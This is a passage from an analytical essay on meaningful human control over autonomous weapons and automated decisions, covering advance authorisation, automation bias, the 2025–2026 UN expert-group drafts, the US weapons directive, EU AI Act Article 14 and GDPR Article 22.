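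Wood is more worried about some systems that do leave the final decision to a person. If an AI system recommends targets and the person defers to it, the judgement comes from the machine even though a human approved every strike. He calls such systems "will-offloading". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly warns that a human in the loop stops being a useful safeguard once they treat the AI's suggestion as something they can't challenge.

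Wood's standard for control is low, however. He holds that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the weapon, although they use it negligently and don't control where the bullets land. That may be true of the gun, but the demand for meaningful human control is mainly about who gets hurt, and control over a weapon helps bystanders only if it extends to what the weapon hits. Wood relies on other rules to protect them, and he assumes that the people using the weapon are trying to obey the law.

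The lawyer Masoud Zamani also favours control at an earlier stage. In *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), he concludes that meaningful human control works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a standard for decisions in battle.

### Reversible actions in computer security

Advance authorisation is easier to defend when people can undo the action. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes basing security software's level of autonomy on five factors: the possible consequences, whether people can reverse the action, how urgent it is, how easily people can verify the result and how exposed the software is to attackers.

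A company might apply these criteria by letting a program cut a staff laptop off the network for 30 minutes without asking, up to 20 laptops an hour. The program would still need approval to delete files or disconnect a server. A mistake would usually interrupt someone's work for half an hour, but waiting for an answer could let an intruder spread. The hourly limit would stop one error from shutting down the whole company.

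Even this authorisation could go wrong. An attacker might imitate an infection so that the program disconnects the security team. And if a surgeon needed a laptop during an operation, reconnecting it afterwards wouldn't reverse the harm.

Ghanem keeps three tasks for people: deciding what the software should do, answering for what it does, and halting it as a last resort. In a 2025 competition that banned human involvement, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in software. This is good evidence that such systems can do useful work without constant approval, though a mistake in a competition doesn't disrupt a real service such as a hospital.

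Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as corrective human involvement, but of a different kind from a veto. Such limits shape a whole series of decisions and can't change one already under way. People must also be able to revise the limits after observing how the system behaves, or Baum and Laux count them as ordinary design. The company could change its laptop rule the next morning. An army could change a weapon's rules between launches, but that wouldn't help anyone in the path of a weapon already launched.

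### What the authoriser has to foresee

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, proposes a demanding test for this sort of control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome wouldn't happen without that order. The commander therefore has to know what situations the weapon will encounter.

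This becomes harder as the area and the time increase. Suppose that things the weapon would wrongly attack, such as bulldozers, turn up at random at an average rate of λ per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one turns up in an area of A square kilometres within T hours is:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λAT)

The table uses a rate of 0.01, or one an hour in every 100 square kilometres.

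| Area | Time | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 15 minutes | 0.25% |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 9.5% |
| 100 km² | 1 hour | 63% |
| 100 km² | 9 hours | 99.99% |

A commander who accepts a 1% risk could authorise the weapon for an hour over about one square kilometre, or for four hours over a quarter of a square kilometre.

The commander also has to know the rate, which can change. If families fleeing a battle made the rate ten times higher, the risk for ten square kilometres and one hour would rise from 9.5% to 63%. An enemy can also change the situation on purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy might move a radar next to a school or hospital while a Harpy NG is circling to find it.

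Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what else a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and how well they are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders could properly assess all this just because a procedure required them to.

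Advance authorisation is therefore least convincing in crowded places, over long periods and against an enemy who adapts. It is also weak when several autonomous systems react to one another, because the authoriser would have to predict what all of them will do. Wood accepts some of these weaknesses. He excludes weapons that keep learning after launch and thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time.

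That brings Wood closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini than it first appears, since they would accept a weapon with no further human involvement if its limits were severe enough. They differ mainly over doubtful cases, where Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid the weapon until states agreed on an exception, while Wood would let a competent user who takes suitable precautions go ahead. On either view, an earlier decision can sometimes make up for a permission that can't change the outcome. It does so for a short attack on tanks in an empty desert, but probably not for a nine-hour search over farmland.

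### When human involvement makes the result worse

A person's involvement can also make the outcome worse, as it did in Douer and Meyer's experiment for the students who would have done better to copy the machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they don't feel fear or anger. But according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, he also acknowledged "daunting problems", such as getting machines to distinguish targets from other things.

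Human review can help even when a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, provided the reviewer catches the machine's mistakes. Suppose a machine wrongly proposes an attack in 2% of cases, and a reviewer misses 30% of wrong proposals in general. If her errors are unrelated to the machine's, 0.6% of cases end in a wrong attack. But if the same blurred images cause both to err, she might miss 90% of the machine's mistakes, and 1.8% of cases would end in a wrong attack.

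Ghanem proposes a measure of this for software, which works for people too:

ρ = (share of the machine's own errors that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted errors that the checker misses)

If ρ is 1, the two fail independently. In the example, ρ is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Ghanem warns that people lose their independence if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own view, which is what happens with most permission requests.

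If careful trials showed that removing the reviewer saved civilian lives, that would be a strong reason to remove her, but it wouldn't show that people still controlled the weapon. Someone who values control only because it prevents harm should accept her removal, while someone who thinks people owe it to one another to make such decisions themselves may not.

### Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill?

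Some critics think it is wrong to delegate a decision to kill to a machine, however well the machine performs. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose argument Amoroso and Tamburrini endorse, holds that even in war people must acknowledge the personhood of those they fight. If a machine decides to attack someone, no human has decided whether that particular person should live or die, and Sparrow finds this deeply disrespectful.

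The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether they are a legitimate target. A soldier can recognise that an enemy is a lawful target and still decide to spare him. The comparison also leaves out the people who sent the robot, who have no equivalent when a lion hunts.

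Artillery is a harder case for Sparrow. A gunner who shells a trench usually knows nothing about the individuals in it, and few people think this makes artillery wrong in itself. If a general decision to attack the soldiers in that trench shows them enough respect, a general decision to send an autonomous weapon there might too. Defenders of the objection could answer that a weapon that selects its targets sorts people into those who will live and those who will die, which a shell doesn't do. The difference is real, but whether it matters morally is debatable, particularly if the selective weapon kills fewer people.

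The dignity objection doesn't quite support the demand for a permission that can change the outcome. It requires a human to think seriously about the target, and the power to refuse doesn't guarantee that. If the overridden operator was deciding whether to attack a person, thought seriously about that person's life and approved, then a human made the decision, as Sparrow wants, even though a refusal would have changed nothing. An officer who approves a strike without thinking has hardly made a decision about the target's life, even if the officer could have stopped the strike.

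### Which disagreements could tests settle?

Tests could settle whether a particular permission still has enough influence over the outcome, and whether reviewers improve the machine's decisions or make them worse. Timed exercises could show how much waiting for a human's answer weakens a navy's defence, so the argument from competition would rely less on guesswork.

Tests could also show whether advance authorisation works for a particular weapon. Before each of 100 simulated missions, the authoriser would list what the weapon might attack. If the weapon never attacked anything that wasn't on the list, it would probably do so in fewer than 3% of missions under similar conditions. If it did so in 20 of the 100 missions, it would be hard to argue that the weapon was simply carrying out the authoriser's decision.

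Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the test results. People who knew every fact about the overridden operator could still disagree about whether the battery was under human control, because some want control to prevent mistakes and others want the system to act on human reasons. They could also disagree about the moral questions of how much danger a ship's crew should accept to protect strangers in an airliner, and whether it would be wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill even if it never chose the wrong person.

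## What military and civilian rules require

A rule about human control can require that a person be present when a system acts, or that the person's answer affect what the system does. Presence is easier to check, but an inspector who checked only that someone had answered would pass two of the administrators in the earlier example, the careful one whose refusals have no effect and the one who approves everything.

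### The draft of December 2025

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on "elements" for a possible new instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a shared draft.

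The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that attacks comply with international law, particularly international humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions.

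The draft doesn't define the phrase, but it lists measures that states should take.

| Measure in the draft | Does it give a person's answer weight? |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Only if the assessment can still change the attack |
| Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements | No, but they limit what the weapon can do without asking |
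| No significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention | Yes, for those changes, if the person can judge them |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | Yes, if a person can trigger it in time |
| Use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects | No, but this also limits what the weapon can do |

The measure on deactivation has a gap because it joins its two options with "and/or". A drone that disarms itself after an hour would comply even if nobody could call it off before then.

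The draft also calls for states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which is the closest it comes to addressing the problem of the administrator who approves everything. It calls for realistic simulations to establish what the weapon can do. States could use the same simulations to test whether operators refuse bad requests, but the draft doesn't call for this.

### What the expert group changed in September 2026

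The group finished its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but it is dated 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. By then the phrase had become "control and human judgment".

Delegations argued at length about the new word order. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an undated automatic transcript of one meeting. Speakers' references to joint statements from the day before suggest that it took place on the afternoon of 1 September. Israel's delegate supported the change because "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could suggest that people had to control the system continuously. Pakistan's delegate objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean a machine controlling itself. The worry was plausible, since Finland's delegate later mentioned a weapon's "self-control" as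 a way to abort an attack.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other changes and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final report dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four terms don't occur in the December version, so they came from another draft. According to Human Rights Watch, the report covers only compliance with international humanitarian law. The chair described its scope slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict.

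The report's definition matters just as much, because it determines which weapons the other elements cover. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Before the group adopted this, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, not its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. A missile battery with an automatic mode could therefore count even if its crew always kept it in semi-automatic mode.

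A weapon that can't fire until someone presses "approve" seems to fall outside the definition, even if that person approves everything, because pressing the button is an intervention. The definition depends on whether a human must act, not on whether they use judgement. Targeting software that only makes recommendations might still be covered if it sends them to a weapon that can also fire by itself. EJIL: Talk! points out that, read literally, the definition could cover parts of a network of sensors and computers merely because they could contribute to an attack.

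The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" in the definition means a group picked out by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. A drone that searches for any tank in a valley to attack would be covered, while one that can only follow the car its pilot has locked onto probably wouldn't be.

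### Must people be able to act on their judgement throughout?

Ireland proposed the strictest wording on whether a person's judgment must have an effect. People could exercise control directly or indirectly, but they would have to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" as long as the system was operating. An operator whose refusals did nothing would clearly fail this requirement.

Singapore's delegate answered that the proposal wasn't feasible because threats in air defence arrive "in a matter of seconds", and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in that time. The delegate also thought the wording implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of an autonomous weapon. Finland's delegate had a similar concern and wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system" because every weapon has a point of no return.

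Norway's delegate replied that the clause didn't require constant control. When the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply that judgement to the system at that moment. Norway also wanted the text to mention reassessment when circumstances change, because the law already requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians.

Norway's reading answers most of Singapore's objection. Nobody can usefully veto a ship's gun firing automatically at a missile five seconds away, but the captain has to decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, and has to reconsider if airliners start to cross the area. Under Norway's reading, an order to switch it off would have to reach the gun and work. This would prevent a captain from leaving the gun on automatic with no way to switch it off, though it wouldn't save an aircraft that the gun mistook for a missile in the last few seconds.

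The clause is harder to reconcile with a drone with no radio link. If a school bus parks beside the drone's target, the law may require a new judgement that nobody can act on. Finland's delegate pointed out that the drone's own software could abort the attack. That would help in situations the programmers had foreseen, but the software would apply their earlier judgement rather than a new one.

The United States instead suggested measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor the system and intervene. Feasibility is already part of the law on precautions, and it would be unreasonable to demand the impossible from a crew under attack. But what counts as feasible depends heavily on whether someone assesses it during design or during use. If a designer leaves out a radio to save weight, the commander can't feasibly call the drone off, even though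 it would have been feasible to build a drone with a radio. This is one reason the loss of the references to design and development matters.

Israel opposed any wording that might require a human determination for each use. Its delegate wanted the text to specify the legal result and let states decide how to achieve it, whether through design, planning or limits set before activation. The strongest argument for this position is that civilians need protection from unlawful attacks rather than a particular procedure. But nobody can observe the result before the attack, so a state relying on this argument would need good evidence from tests that the weapon complies.

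Pakistan's delegate explained that if the text required only care and diligence, a commander who acted diligently would meet the requirement "whatever the system was capable of". Care is a standard of conduct, and a person can meet it without having capacity, which is the ability to act. The administrator whose refusals don't work is careful but lacks that ability.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between these. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC thought states should treat the listed measures as a minimum requirement. Australia and Canada disagreed because they thought the right measures depended on the circumstances.

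Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its understanding, "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye's reading doesn't bind other states, but it shows that a government can accept the report while reading the phrase this narrowly.

### The mandate of November 2026

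The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, the chair says the group recommended that the conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudging what kind of instrument they might become, and that it decide by consensus how the work would continue.

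Support for a treaty was growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban and other limits on such weapons, counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate based on the draft. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties, a majority, and 76 states in all. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to discuss the issue wouldn't resolve the remaining issues.

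The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority had at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the final morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said in the corridors.

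CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. These measures could be a treaty protocol or a political declaration. The decision requires consensus, so any party can block it.

### What Russia, China and the treaty's supporters want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Under this approach, a state could count any permission as control, and other governments would have no agreed test for challenging it.

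China's position is more mixed. At the September session, its delegate wanted human control to be the core of the text and preferred the original phrase, "human judgment and control". But China also wanted to keep the statement that control needn't be constant, objected to listing limits on duration and area, and proposed that developers include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed".

Supporters of stronger rules disagree about "indirect" control. Sri Lanka called it a legal loophole because it could reduce control to programming before the mission, whereas Norway and Bulgaria accepted it. Nigeria warned against "nominal or ineffective" human involvement and wanted to limit how many attacks a weapon could make by itself. Norway also supported such a limit, with new authorisation required once the weapon reached it. Requiring permission between groups of attacks would prevent an early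 mistake from being repeated indefinitely.

Belgium noticed that the draft rule required a human to authorise substantial changes to a mission but didn't say which human. A weapon could therefore propose a new target area, and an employee of its manufacturer could approve it without knowing anything about the battle. Belgium wanted the approval to come from a person operating the system. An operator would be better placed to decide, but would still need time and information.

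### The American standard

The U.S. directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording dates from 2023 and may change, because an update was due by 3 September 2026.

The directive requires more than a person's presence. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the weapon's interface must be "readily understandable" to trained operators so that they can make informed decisions. Testing must cover realistic conditions. An annotated copy from the think tank CNAS (2023) shows that the directive also applies to design and development, so officials can ask about the missing radio before anyone builds the weapon.

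The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reads the standard as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a system when necessary. On that reading, the directive would cover cases where a person's refusal fails to stop the system. But if every autonomous weapon already had to let an operator end an engagement, the directive's separate category for operator-supervised weapons would be largely redundant.

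American diplomats defend the flexible wording by arguing that no single threshold suits every weapon. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city. They also argue that fixed standards would slow American forces against enemies who ignore them, and that existing law already holds commanders and operators responsible. These are good reasons to set different minimums for different weapons, but they don't explain why a particular weapon should have no stated minimum, since no one can test whether its human input is "appropriate" until someone specifies what is appropriate for that weapon.

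At the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. Pakistan's distinction applies directly to this phrase, which guards better against careless approval than against an operator's inability to stop the weapon. Someone who approves every target without looking may not satisfy it, but an operator who thinks hard and refuses in good faith does, even if the weapon fires anyway.

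In September the United States was stricter on one point. The draft would have ensured that those responsible for a weapon "can" limit its effects. The American delegate said this was too weak, because people must actually limit the effects where the law requires it. Having the power to refuse permission wouldn't meet that standard if someone needed to refuse and didn't.

In June 2026 a U.S. Senate committee produced a text on supervision, intervention, monitoring data and records. It has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. Monitoring data could be more useful than another general phrase, because investigators could use it to count how often people answered too late or refused without stopping the system.

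### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring staff or scoring people's credit, to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. A coding agent that asks before deleting a folder usually won't be classed as high-risk.

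Article 14 was due to apply to these listed uses from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

The article lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
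- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A refusal that has no effect would clearly breach this requirement. The last two items concern o, the term in the causal weight formula for the chance that a refusal takes effect. The article sets no deadline for the system to halt, but a stop that always came too late could hardly count as effective oversight.

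Article 14 does less to prevent people from approving everything. It requires the system's design to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still have it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An organisation could meet these requirements and still have reviewers who approve almost all bad requests. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of bad requests that reviewers must refuse.

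The Act is more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police and border work. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, only 9% of false matches get past both, but if the second person copies the first, 30% do. The checks therefore need to be separate, and a log with two names on it doesn't prove that they were.

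### When European law treats a human decision as automated

European data-protection law deals more directly with whether the human reviewer influenced the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

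Guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities in 2018 rules that out. If someone routinely applies the computer's result without actual influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The administrator whose refusals don't work and the one who approves everything would both fail this test because neither influences the outcome.

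In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had been involved, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had little protection, because the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to her and the lender wasn't able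 to.

The judgment treats the earlier step that largely settled the outcome as the legal decision. A comparable rule for targeting would treat a computer's list of targets as the decision if officers approved nearly everything on it. The system's developers and the commanders who chose how to use it would then have to justify the list itself.

The SCHUFA test, like Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility, does not distinguish careful review from arbitrary overrides. A lender that overrules 20 of 1,000 low scores draws on the score just as strongly whether its staff found 20 mistakes or picked 20 applicants at random. Regulators therefore also need to look at how the reviewers worked, as the 2018 guidance does.

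Failing the test doesn't always make a decision unlawful. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. As in the proposal for classifying banks' AI agents, an empty approval puts the decision in a different category, with different safeguards.

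### Presence, effect and evidence

The table compares what each rule or proposal would do about the two administrators, and what evidence an inspector would need.

| Rule or proposal | What it mainly regulates | Catches refusals that don't work? | Catches someone who approves everything? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the September 2026 report | Whether a human act is necessary | No | No | Tests of what the weapon does without an operator |
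| Measures in the December 2025 draft | A human role, and limits set in advance | Partly, through deactivation | Barely, through automation bias | Orders, mission limits and deactivation tests |
| Ireland's proposed clause | The effect of a judgement | Yes | No | Timed trials of refusals during operation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether the design allows human judgement | Partly | Not directly | Realistic tests with trained operators |
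| "Good faith human judgement and care" | The person's conduct | No | Possibly | Records of what the person knew and considered |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The ability to understand, override and stop | Yes | Only through the word "effectively" | Trials of overriding and stopping the system |
| Article 22 of the GDPR, with the 2018 guidance | The person's actual influence | Yes | Yes | Outcomes, refusals, and reviewers' authority and access to data |

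None of these rules specifically requires a seeded test. Regulators could ask for one without new legislation, since Article 14 already requires effective oversight and the directive requires realistic testing.

The data-protection test catches the most cases, but it usually applies after someone has complained. That can be enough for a loan, because a lender can reconsider its refusal and pay compensation. After a mistaken strike, evidence that the approving officer had no influence on the decision may help a court assign responsibility, but it can't undo the strike. Armed forces would need to produce the same kind of evidence before using the weapon.
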